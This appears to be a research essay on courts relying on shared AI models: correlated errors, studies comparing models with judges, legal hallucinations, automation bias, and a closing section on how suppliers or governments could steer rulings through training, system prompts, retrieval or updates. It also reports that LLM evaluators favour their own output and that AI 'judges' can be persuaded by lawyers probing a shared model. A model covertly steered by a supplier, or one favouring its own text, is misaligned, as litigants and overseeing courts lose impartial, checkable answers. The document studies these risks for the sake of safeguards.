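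Retraining a model on the same data does not help if the data are the problem. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a small group of qualified people who do not appear in the sample. The sample then contains no evidence that these people are qualified, so all classifiers trained on it may reject the same person. In the worst case, the amount of data needed to reduce the chance of joint failure to a level γ grows in proportion to log(1/γ). Cohen and colleagues also find that training each classifier on its own independent data is usually more efficient than making the training method replicable.

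These proofs cover yes-or-no classification, and Cohen and colleagues leave text generation and models with shared pretrained components to future work. The distinction is still useful for a court choosing between suppliers. Three companies can train their models separately but on mostly the same published opinions. If those opinions barely cover a county's unusual probate rule, all three models may get it wrong.

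## How the mistakes of AI models compare with those of human judges

Judges who avoid AI still overlook facts, misread precedents and disagree with one another about identical cases. Whether a shared model makes a court worse therefore depends on how its errors compare with the human errors it replaces, both in number and in how consistently they affect the same kind of case.

### How much judges disagree

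Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann gave 61 American federal judges a routine dispute to decide, and Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, later gave the same case materials to AI models. A passenger was severely injured while her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and similar losses at $750,000. According to the materials, Kansas capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska had no cap. The judges had to decide only which state's law applied, a choice that changed the damages by $500,000.

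Some judges decided the case as a Wyoming court, under a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. Others decided it as a South Dakota court, under a looser standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where the driver and passenger both lived when the accident happened. They also switched the two states around and varied whether the passenger or the driver was more sympathetic, which produced eight versions of the case.

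Thirteen judges received the same version, with a South Dakota court, a Kansas accident, two Nebraska residents and a sympathetic passenger. Six chose Kansas law and seven chose Nebraska law. Across all eight versions, judges chose the law that the researchers considered correct 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult, so they may have disagreed more than they would in a real case. In other ways the experiment was easier than real life. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on criminal risk assessment, uses "noise" to mean the influence of fatigue, a defendant's demeanour and other cues that reveal little about the case. Judges working from identical papers have fewer such cues, but they also lose useful information that a written record can miss, such as signs of remorse.

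The judges' errors were not independent either. Of the 26 judges who chose the "wrong" law in the South Dakota versions, 14 made the same mistake of looking at where the two people lived at the time of the trial instead of the accident. The judges also seemed reluctant to limit the passenger's compensation. They applied the cap in 31 per cent of cases, while the law called for it in 46 per cent. Posner and Saran caution, however, that the sample is too small to establish a bias against caps.

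When the South Dakota standard pointed to Kansas law and its cap, 17 of 23 judges wrongly chose Nebraska law. When most judges lean towards the same mistake, a panel is wrong more often than a single judge. If three of these judges voted independently, their majority would be wrong about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for one judge.

Irrelevant information can also push many judges in the same direction. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman cite a laboratory experiment in which an arbitrary number affected sentences at least as much as precedent did (*Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*).

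### The same accident, decided by models

Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-5 each version of the case 25 times. It chose the expected law in all 200 runs. Because the runs all came from one model, they measure how stable its answer is and are not equivalent to 200 judges. Posner and Saran also checked whether GPT-5 might have learned the answers from Klerman and Spamann's paper. The model could not identify the source of the materials, and several times it confidently credited them to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

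They then repeated the experiment with seven other models.

| Decision-maker | Developer | Chose the expected law (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 92 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 90 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 75 |
| 61 federal judges | | 52 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 50 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 50 |

GPT-4.1 had almost the same average as the judges, but it was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case, even though Wyoming has the simpler rule. Ten of the 13 human judges who applied Wyoming law got it right. If a Wyoming court had adopted GPT-4.1's answers, it would have decided every such dispute under the wrong state's law. Posner and Saran suggest that the model may have tended to apply the law of the parties' home state whatever the governing rule was.

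GPT-4o made no mistakes in the Wyoming cases. A court that accepted an update from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-4.1 would have started getting this question wrong every time.

The weaker models failed in different ways. GPT-4o and both Llama models tended to avoid the cap, as the judges had. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed Wyoming's rule more reliably than South Dakota's standard, while GPT-4.1 did the opposite. All 21 of GPT-4o's wrong answers came in South Dakota cases with two Kansas residents, where the judges also did worst. Twelve of the 21 opinions confused where the parties lived at the time of the accident with where they lived later, as did nine of the 17 mistaken judges. A judge checking GPT-4o's draft could easily have made the same mistake.

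The perfect scores depend on the researchers' reading of the law. South Dakota's standard lists several connections for a court to weigh, including the place of the injury, and Posner and Saran doubt that it permits only one answer. If they are right, some of the judges' "errors" were legitimate decisions, and the two best models took the same side of an open question in every run.

### Law against fairness

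Posner and Saran's first experiment, reported in *Judge AI* (2026), used a much less ordinary case. It adapted a test in which 31 federal judges had decided an appeal modelled on one from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military leader had been convicted of aiding atrocities, and the question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had directed his help specifically at the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that supported upholding the conviction, and others received one that supported reversing it. The defendant was either a remorseful man who had worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal.

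The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unrepentant defendant than that of the remorseful one, and the precedent had no reliable effect on them. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was remorseful, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only 40 per cent of the judges did. Law students who took the same test behaved more like GPT-4o than like the judges.

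Three of the 31 judges also made the mistake of voting to reverse the conviction while giving reasons for upholding it, but GPT-4o's decisions always matched its reasons.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a human judge. They told it that real judges respond to sympathy, but the defendant's character still had no measurable effect on its decisions. They also gave it a famous essay in which five fictional judges with different philosophies decide one case. It predicted that those judges would split on the war crimes appeal as well, but when told to apply each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. When they asked how 25 federal judges would vote, it predicted 17 or 18 votes for conviction in all four versions of the case. A court therefore could not count on reproducing the variety among real judges by telling GPT-4o to imagine a group of them.

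Posner and Saran ran 14 further tests, using GPT-4o at other settings and other models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. In 12 of them, the model again resembled the students more than the judges. Both exceptions were tests of GPT-4.1, whose behaviour changed with its "temperature", a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. At 0.7 it tended to do the opposite of what the precedent supported, and at 1.0 it followed the precedent. These comparisons are imperfect because GPT-4o and some of the other models received only summaries of the longest documents, and the summaries may have left out details about the defendant.

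Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found similar rigidity on a larger scale. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide fairly. Humans balanced the two, but their decisions varied far more than the models' did.

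Unlike Posner and Saran, Katz and Zamir found that precedents had little effect on the models. The difference may come from the tasks, since the precedent in the war crimes case settled what the rule was, while Katz and Zamir used cases in which the rule conflicted with fairness.

Models from different companies can be equally consistent and still disagree. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models advised on whether someone should break a contract for a better offer if they could fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, Gemini Pro 71.3 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent of the time. The models were giving advice, not rulings, but the results suggest what could happen when the law leaves room for values. If two courts bought different models, their litigants might face a new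 disparity that depended on which model the court bought instead of on the judge.

### Mistakes in legal research

Judges mostly use AI for research, where it makes other kinds of errors. The most familiar is hallucination, in which a model presents false content as fact. Posner and Saran cite a 2024 study by Matthew Dahl and colleagues in which general models hallucinated on 58 to 88 per cent of legal queries. In a later study that Ho co-authored, commercial legal products still hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time, despite claims that retrieval would eliminate invented authorities.

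Those rates are out of date because the products and their underlying models have changed. Newer rates are hard to find. Ho and Martin report that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters declined to take part in other efforts to compare providers.

Ho and Martin found serious errors when they tested Westlaw's tool for comparing laws across jurisdictions. When asked to find all federal crimes in the US Code, it found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research and invented 121. In August 2026, they asked it to compare the open-meeting laws of ten states, which require public bodies to deliberate in public. For Pennsylvania it analysed a law on funding municipal pensions, and for Texas it used parts of the Election Code. It gave no answer for Tennessee, although the state has an Open Meetings Act.

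Claude Fable 5 gave a more complete and accurate answer for at least seven of the ten states. It found the right laws in Pennsylvania, Texas and Tennessee, but missed Tennessee's penalties for violations. The comparison used a single query, and Ho and Martin want courts to have access to general models, so the result is more a reason for courts to run their own tests than a reliable ranking.

The Pennsylvania error is more worrying for a court system than an invented case. The pension law is real, so checking that the citation exists would not catch the mistake. Searches of an unchanged database also tend to return the same documents, so another judge asking the same question might well receive the same wrong law. Ho and Martin did not test whether the error repeats.

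Human researchers also miss things, but not necessarily the same things as AI models. In a 2010 dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer of the US Supreme Court included a 43-page appendix listing federal officials whom the president could remove only for good reason. Ho and Martin gave the same task to STARA, a Stanford research system that combines a language model with a structured version of the statutes. In less than an hour, it found 93 per cent of the officials on Breyer's list and at least eight others who plausibly belonged there.

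One of the eight was the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose protection from removal the Supreme Court struck down about a decade later. The justice's chambers and the system each found provisions that the other missed, so a court using both would have had a better list than either produced. The court would lose that advantage if its clerks stopped doing their own searches.

### Answers that change with the question

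Some legal scholars hope that models will make interpretation more uniform. According to *Not ready for the bench* (2025), for example, David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel argue in their work on contracts that models need not be perfectly accurate, because "good enough" ones would still be cheaper and more consistent than the current system. Their argument depends on models giving consistent answers, which they tested on only five scenarios, with 20 paraphrases of each question.

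Larger tests have found much less consistency. Jonathan Choi put five legal questions to ChatGPT, each in 2,000 different wordings, and found that its answers depended heavily on the phrasing. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme repeatedly asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win a series of disputes, using the same wording each time and setting the temperature to zero to reduce random variation. According to Posner and Saran, some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions. GPT-5's 200 consistent rulings came from a newer model and a single dispute, so they do not show that inconsistency is no longer a problem.

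In a dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom first proposed consulting AI models on the ordinary meaning of words. Nielsen and colleagues argue that the chat window made the result look more stable than it was, because it shows one answer and hides how much the model's answers vary. In a later case, Newsom collected several answers from several models and looked for what they had in common.

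Models may still predict ordinary readers' judgments fairly well on average. Ho and Martin describe an experiment in which models did about as well as judges at predicting the consensus meaning of disputed phrases. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025) replicated three earlier studies and found that models reproduced patterns in laypeople's judgments of what is reasonable. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026), however, reports on a newer study in which chatbots matched people well in some areas but not in others.

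A model whose answers change with the wording of a question can produce scattered errors when judges type their own questions into a chat window, and shared errors when they use a court product with a standard template. If 1,000 judges each phrase a question differently, some may get one answer and some the other. A judge could also keep rephrasing until the model gave the answer the judge wanted. A template removes this variation by asking the question the same way for everyone, but if the vendor's wording happens to produce the wrong answer, every judge who uses the template may get it.

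### What uniform answers gain and lose

Equal treatment is the most direct argument for uniformity. The passenger in the accident case could gain or lose $500,000 depending on which of 13 judges decided it. A model that always applied the same law would remove that element of chance. Lawyers could also predict the result and settle more cases.

A shared model might also improve the worst human performance. Ho and Martin cite a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues' in about 75 per cent of comparisons. The professors rated 3.5 per cent of the AI answers as harmful, compared with nearly 40 per cent of one colleague's answers.

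Defenders of variation reply that varied errors cancel out, but this helps some people much more than others. Suppose that judges set damages correctly on average, with a standard deviation of $100,000, while a model always awards $40,000 too little. If the judges' errors follow a bell curve, their awards miss the right figure by about $80,000 on average, so the model is usually closer in any single case. Over 1,000 independent cases, however, the judges' total would usually be within about $6 million of the correct amount, while the model would underpay claimants by $40 million.

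An insurer that pays hundreds of these awards benefits when the judges' errors cancel out, but a claimant whose only award is $100,000 too low is no better off when a stranger's is $100,000 too high. Canceling errors protects an individual litigant mainly when several people consider the same case independently, as on an appeal panel.

A consistent $40,000 error should also be easier to correct than scattered ones, because the vendor can fix it for every court at once. But someone has to notice it first, and that is easier when independent judges reach different figures that a court can compare with the model's. A fix also changes only future answers, and earlier rulings stand unless someone reopens them. The drop from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 on Wyoming's rule shows that an update can also introduce an error, which would affect every court using the model at the same time.

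Uniformity could also make courts easier to manipulate. When Ho and Martin asked a model a question containing an invented holding, its answer relied on the holding as if it were real. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports a study that found AI "judges" can be "very persuadable". A lawyer who found an argument that misled one human judge would have to start again with the next. If many courts used the same model, the lawyer could test arguments on it privately and then use the best one in all those courts. So far this is only a possibility, though Newsom listed manipulation by lawyers and litigants among the risks of using models to interpret texts.

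Variation among judges also helps the law develop. The US Supreme Court often takes up a question because appeals courts have answered it differently, which lets the justices compare the arguments and their consequences. If one model shaped the research and drafts in all of those courts, they might agree before anyone had properly tested the alternative. Posner and Saran suggest that judges' different philosophies may be a collective strength that models cannot yet reproduce.

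### Which tasks suit which argument

The case for uniformity is strongest where a court can check the answer. Such tasks include applying Wyoming's rule, calculating a filing deadline and listing the states that have a certain statute. Judges gain little from disagreeing about them, and a court can test a model on known examples before relying on it. Testing GPT-4.1 on even a handful of Wyoming cases would have exposed its failure.

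The evidence is less clear on whether models or judges better predict what defendants will do. A 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors, which Posner and Saran discuss, found that a statistical model for bail decisions in New York could have reduced jailing by 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. But Nielsen and colleagues cite research in which about 10 per cent of judges outperformed a risk assessment tool, so requiring every judge to follow the tool would lose those judges' better decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that comparisons between judges and algorithms give mixed results overall.

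In legal research, a common tool can give every chambers a thorough first list of cases, but someone should also search independently when a missing case could change the result. Breyer's appendix is a good example of what two separate searches can add.

Variation is much easier to justify where the law requires a choice between values. A paper by Eric Alston and William Lehr, presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), identifies three kinds of case that call for this sort of judgment: those with facts the law did not anticipate, those with settled facts that could fall on either side of a legal standard, and those where a judge must weigh things that have no common measure. A model cannot make these choices neutral. *The Law of Conservation of Judgment* (2024) argues that using AI to interpret the constitution only moves value judgments to another stage,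 where they may become more dispersed or more concentrated. These judgments become more concentrated when many judges adopt one model's answer.

Posner would keep people in charge of close cases for a similar reason. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said he wanted "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

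Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will turn to models most often in difficult cases, where judges are unsure and want an answer but the model is more likely to fail. Their hypothesis fits the trampoline case. By his own account, Newsom had thought about the question for "hours and hours (and hours)" and found the dictionaries unhelpful before he tried a chatbot.

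## Whether judges, lawyers and appeals catch a shared error

A model's wrong answer becomes a wrong ruling only if several people let it through. The judge can reject the draft, the losing side's lawyer can object, and a higher court can reverse the decision. These checks work best when each person has formed their own view of the law, so they weaken if everyone has consulted the same model or a similar one.

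### A deadline counted from the wrong day

Suppose a state gives lenders four years to sue over an unpaid credit card, counting from the borrower's last payment. The AI model behind many of its courts' tools instead counts from the date the lender wrote off the debt, usually about six months later. One borrower made her last payment on 1 March 2020. The lender wrote off the debt on 1 September 2020 and sued her on 1 June 2024, three months too late. She moves to dismiss, and the court's AI tool drafts an order denying her motion because the lender had until September 2024.

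The draft gives little reason for suspicion because it cites a real statute and its arithmetic is right for the date it uses. The mistake changes the result only when a lender sues during the six-month gap, and then it always helps the lender. A court that tried the tool on a handful of old motions might never notice the mistake.

Courts already grant claims that were filed too late, even when no AI is involved. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted default judgment, meaning that the lender won because the borrower did not respond. In 4 per cent, the court should have refused judgment altogether, for example because the lender had sued too late. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case and must verify more than a dozen requirements. In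 a random sample of 92 requests, the researchers found six that the court should have rejected but did not.

### How judges treat risk scores

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it adequately. The longest record of how judges respond to such suggestions comes from risk assessment tools, which score a defendant's chance of reoffending or missing court. Most of these tools are simple statistical formulas that have little in common with language models, but the research on them covers actual court decisions.

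Virginia introduced risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just above and just below the cut-off for recommending diversion, a sentence without jail or prison. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Although the scores influenced judges, fewer than half of the offenders recommended for diversion received it. The paper found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

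Judges resist the risk scores partly because of defendants' age. Young people have higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 points if judges had fully followed them.

Judges in Kentucky already received a risk level for each defendant before June 2011. The state then began recommending that they not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The risk predictions did not change, but *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found that decisions without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, or roughly 50 per cent. These figures imply that the share of such cases decided without money bail rose from about 20–30 per cent to 30–45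 per cent, so judges still overrode the recommendation more than half the time.

Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a violent crime, whoever designed the recommendation takes part of the blame that would otherwise fall on the judge. A draft order could have a similar effect, because a judge who follows the court's approved tool may expect less criticism for a mistake than one who departs from it.

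In the first randomised field trial of a risk assessment tool, judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, but their errors about who would reoffend did not change significantly, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. The 70 per cent figure overstates the tool's influence, since judges would have made some of the same decisions without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence so far does not suggest over-reliance and that risk scores have had modest effects at most.

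This is good evidence against assuming that judges simply obey machines. But a judge can disregard a score in a moment, whereas a judge who rejects a draft order has to write another. Judges also have their own views about whether a 19-year-old deserves leniency, but a judge who asks an AI tool when a limitation period starts may be asking because they don't know.

### Reading an AI draft

Worledge and colleagues built an AI tool to help the Los Angeles court review debt cases, and tested it on 66 law students. The tool runs on GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model that got Wyoming's accident rule wrong every time in Posner and Saran's experiment. For each legal requirement, it recommends an answer and quotes the passages in the file that support it. Averaged across the requirements, students who used the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't. They were also about 26 per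 cent faster.

The experiment included a limitation period. Students had to decide whether the lender had properly shown the last payment date and sued within four years of it. Unaided students were right 78 per cent of the time, aided students 88 per cent and the tool alone 87 per cent. Across all the requirements, aided students caught most of the tool's mistakes. They also accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly, but they gained more accuracy from the tool's correct advice than they lost this way.

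Before they started, the students received 80 minutes of training in the legal requirements, so they knew which date mattered and could use the quotations to check whether the tool had found it. But the judge in the invented case is relying on the tool for the rule itself, so an accurate quotation giving the date of the write-off would make the wrong order look well supported.

Errors of this kind are also harder to spot than invented cases. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described AI answers from Westlaw and Lexis that sounded reasonable but cited real cases for principles those cases did not support. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) reports a survey of 380 Indian law students. Those who had repeatedly met fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who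 had met none. The survey cannot show that the bad experiences caused the extra checking. If they did, a misread deadline would not prompt more checking, because nobody would notice it.

The largest experiment with sitting judges took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One received a chatbot called JudgeGPT and training in using it, another received the chatbot but only a general course on law and technology, and the third received only the general course. JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes.

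In nearly 60 per cent of their prompts, the judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a law or procedure. In about another fifth, they handed over substantive work, for instance by asking what the right decision was or requesting an order with little input of their own. The targeted training shifted judges from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are hardest to verify, towards summarising and improving text. Mehmood and colleagues did not measure how often judges accepted a wrong answer. Neither their experiment nor the one in Los Angeles gave sitting judges a draft with a planted legal error, which would be the most direct test of anchoring, the influence of a first answer on later judgment.

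Anchoring does affect judges in other experiments, including the one in which an arbitrary number influenced sentences. Nielsen and colleagues warn that a chatbot's answer could have the same effect. They also describe research by John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li on a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decide first and then ask the model to justify the decision. Because the model's arguments always support what the judge already thinks, errors in them are easy to overlook. A judge who suspects the borrower of stalling might accept the September deadline for the same reason.

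Experts can also ignore or resist a model. Spiro's forecasting study found no detectable spread of the models' errors to people. Spiro separately tested whether human forecasters had come to share the models' pattern of bias across five topics. The correlation between the two patterns was 0.87 before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 afterwards. Copying would produce the opposite change, but with only five topics the drop could easily be chance.

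Spiro suggests that the models learned biases people already held. If so, a model may be least useful for catching the mistakes judges are most inclined to make, because it would make the same ones, whereas a colleague might object.

### Asking a model to check a model

A careful judge might ask an AI tool to review the draft. Rodriguez (2026), the federal judge in Texas who uses AI for draft rulings, describes testing it both to draft factual findings and to review his chambers' own work. If the same model drafts and reviews a ruling, it may repeat its misreading and leave the September deadline uncorrected. A model from another developer would help only if it did not share the error.

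How the judge asks the second model can also affect its answer. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening step could change the verdicts of AI systems that evaluate other work, even though those systems could inspect the evidence themselves. A judge would therefore get a more independent answer by giving the second model only the statute and the dates than by asking it to confirm a draft that calls the suit timely.

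Models also show self-preference, a tendency to rate their own output above equally good work by people or other models. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng demonstrated this with news summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). The preference grew stronger when they trained models to recognise their own text better. Koki Wataoka and co-authors offered a simpler explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). They found that models gave higher ratings than people did to text that was more predictable to the models, whether or not the models had written it.

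Suppose the lender's lawyer writes a brief with the same model the court uses, while the borrower writes hers without AI. The court asks the model for a bench memo, an internal document that compares the arguments and recommends a result. If the model's preference for its own writing carries over to this task, the memo could favour the lender's brief partly because of how it reads. If both sides used the model, neither would gain an advantage, but the memo would be less likely to question a mistake in both briefs. The evidence for this preference comes from laboratory tests, and nobody has shown that it affected a ruling.

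In Mehmood and colleagues' experiment in Pakistan, a GPT model compared opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the experiment began. It chose the later opinion about 59 per cent of the time for judges given JudgeGPT and training, and 42 per cent for judges without JudgeGPT. The first group's later opinions contained more AI-written text, so the model may have chosen them partly for their familiar style. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices 70.6 per cent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. This makes the measure credible overall but does not rule out some bias towards AI-written passages.

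### Who caught the errors that reached rulings

The mistakes in the known court cases were much easier to spot than a misread deadline would be. In one, a Georgia trial judge relied on two nonexistent cases in an order refusing to reopen a divorce, and the wife pointed this out in her appeal brief. Freed (2025) explains in *Georgia court confronts lawyer's apparent use of AI* that the trial court had taken both citations from the husband's lawyer, who then cited more fictitious cases on appeal. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia vacated the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and penalised the lawyer.

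The lawyer had apparently drafted the judge's order as well, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025). Judges in many state courts routinely ask lawyers for proposed orders. A likely AI error could therefore reach the Georgia ruling without the judge using AI, and the usual review before signing didn't catch it.

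Georgia's higher courts have since dealt with similar cases. In May 2026, the state's Supreme Court vacated an order denying a new trial to a woman convicted of murder. The trial court had used a prosecutor's brief that cited non-existent cases (Bloomberg Government, *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs*, 2026). A month later, the Court of Appeals called it "regrettable" that another trial court had signed a lawyer's draft containing hallucinated authority (Berman, *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, 2026).

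Two federal judges have acknowledged that their staff used AI. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals withdrew a ruling in July 2025 after a lawyer for the defendant company wrote to him about invented quotations and misdescribed cases. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate replaced an order the same month after lawyers for the state attorney general pointed out that it named people who were not parties and quoted words that were not in the statute. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley published that October, the judges said that an intern had used ChatGPT in Neals's chambers, that a law clerk had used Perplexity in Wingate's, and that both drafts had gone out before the usual review.

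In the Georgia divorce and both federal cases, a lawyer for the losing side found the error by looking for a case, quotation or person that wasn't there. That kind of search would not reveal a misread statute, because nothing would be missing. The most widely cited count of AI errors in court, a public database, has the same problem because it can include only errors that somebody noticed. It listed more than 2,293 incidents by July 2026, according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026).

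These cases show that AI errors can get past judges. But they came from separate mistakes by separate people, and none involved one model's error spreading through a court's own tool.

### The opposing lawyer and the appeal

The borrower's lawyer has the strongest reason to look for the mistake in the invented case, and could find it by reading the statute. But if the lawyer asks the same model whether the suit is late, the answer will be no, and the lawyer may never file the motion. The error would then affect the outcome without appearing in any ruling. Many borrowers have no lawyer. Worledge and colleagues report that borrowers respond in only 6 per cent of the debt cases filed in the Los Angeles court.

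Suppose the judge and the borrower's lawyer would each miss the error half the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it in 25 of every 100 cases. If their failures have a correlation of 0.46, the average that Chen measured between different models on a general mix of questions, both miss it in about 37. If they both accept the same model's answers, the second check adds nothing and both miss it in 50.

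An appeal should be a good remedy for this kind of error, because higher courts decide questions of law without deferring to the trial judge. But in most American courts the borrower cannot appeal a refusal to dismiss the case until the case ends, and she may settle before then. Appeals courts also usually decline to consider arguments that a party did not make in the trial court. Berman mentions a litigant who, for this reason, lost the right to complain that a court had relied on fictional cases. The borrower could have the same problem if her lawyer argued that the suit was late but accepted the model's starting date.

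The only large-scale evidence on appeals after judges received a common AI tool is again from Pakistan. Districts where the share of judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training was 20 percentage points higher resolved about 6 per cent more cases. They also had about 0.15 fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, a reduction of less than 1 per cent, but this was not statistically significant after the strictest corrections.

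This is some reassurance that faster work did not produce many obviously bad rulings. However, a losing party will appeal only if it recognises that the decision is worth challenging and can afford to do so. The number of reversals would be more informative, but Mehmood and colleagues expect to need several years to measure it properly.

### When courts stop disagreeing

Even if nobody appeals the borrower's case, other judges may reach the opposite conclusion in similar cases. Higher courts can see from such disagreement that a legal question is unsettled. State courts of appeal look for it in the decisions below them, much as the US Supreme Court does.

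Suppose the statute is ambiguous and judges working alone would split evenly over the starting date. Twenty independent rulings would almost certainly include some on each side. If each judge instead adopts the model's reading nine times in ten and decides independently the rest of the time, each ruling has a 5 per cent chance of departing from that reading. The chance that all twenty rulings follow it is about 36 per cent (0.95²⁰).

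The twenty-first judge would see what looked like settled law. The rulings would also enter legal databases, where an AI tool could find them and pass them to the model as support for its original mistake. Using several models might not prevent this. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed in every run of the accident case, even where the law was arguably open.

No court has reported losing a signal in this way, and the signal was never perfect. Most trial rulings do not bind other judges, and many are hard to find. Nielsen and colleagues cite figures showing that unpublished opinions rose from 62 per cent of federal appeals courts' decisions in 1987 to about 86 per cent in 2024. Even without AI, lawyers who bring thousands of debt cases can persuade many judges to sign nearly identical orders, but a higher court can see that one law firm wrote them all. Twenty orders drafted with the same AI model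 may carry different names and not mention the model, so a higher court could miss their common source.

### What the parties are told

Disclosing AI use could help a higher court decide how much weight to give such agreement, and could prompt a lawyer to check the ruling more closely. The Los Angeles and Riverside rule that CalMatters reported would often do neither, because it covers only documents that AI wrote in full. The rule might not cover the borrower's order if the judge had rewritten the opening paragraph. A judge who took the deadline from an AI research memo but wrote the order personally would not have to disclose the memo either.

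Some courts ask more of lawyers. Fulton County Superior Court's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued eleven days after the Georgia divorce decision, covers AI use and the certification of citations in briefs and proposed orders. It applies to lawyers and self-represented parties in one judge's division. Certification should catch an invented case before a judge signs the order, but it would not catch the error involving the borrower's deadline.

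There are reasonable objections to making judges disclose every use of AI. Judges do not normally reveal what a law clerk contributed, and labeling rulings as AI-assisted could encourage losing parties to attack sound ones. If the rule covered every AI-assisted search on Westlaw, so many rulings would soon carry the label that readers would learn little from it.

The comparison with clerks is weaker for shared errors, because a clerk's error usually affects one judge's cases, while a model's error can affect hundreds of judges. A useful notice would identify the model, its version, and whether it was used to research the law, summarise the file or propose the result. Courts could also keep this information in their own records without putting it on every order. If the borrower eventually won her appeal, the court could search for other orders that relied on the same model for the same deadline.

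## How a supplier or a government could influence rulings through a model

The model in the borrower's case counted the deadline from the wrong date by accident. The judge would have received the same draft if somebody had caused the error deliberately to help lenders win. A court can't tell what caused an error from the wrong answer alone, so if it suspects outside influence, it has to ask who could have changed the answer and what records they left.

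Capture is an outside party's continuing ability to shape a court's decisions through something the court depends on. One steered ruling would be serious but would not by itself amount to capture. A company or government could have this ability without using it, and judges who knew about it might still feel some pressure.

### The points of control

At least eight things can change what a judge reads, what outsiders learn about the judge's thinking, or whether the tool works at all.

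| Point of control | Who holds it | What a court can see | Does influence need intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Model developer, or a vendor that retrains a model | Any published principles, and the answers | No |
| System prompt | Developer and court vendor | Usually nothing | No |
| Retrieval ranking | Court vendor | The documents returned, but not the ones left out | No |
| Output filters | Developer, cloud host or vendor | Refusals, but not always omissions | No |
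| Updates | Developer and vendor | A notice, if anyone sends one | No |
| Selective service to courts | Developer or vendor | Nothing, unless the court compares accounts | Usually |
| Access to judges' queries | Whoever stores them | The contract or terms of use | Yes, to exploit them |
| Price and withdrawal | Developer, host or vendor, and governments with power over them | The bill, or the loss of service | No |

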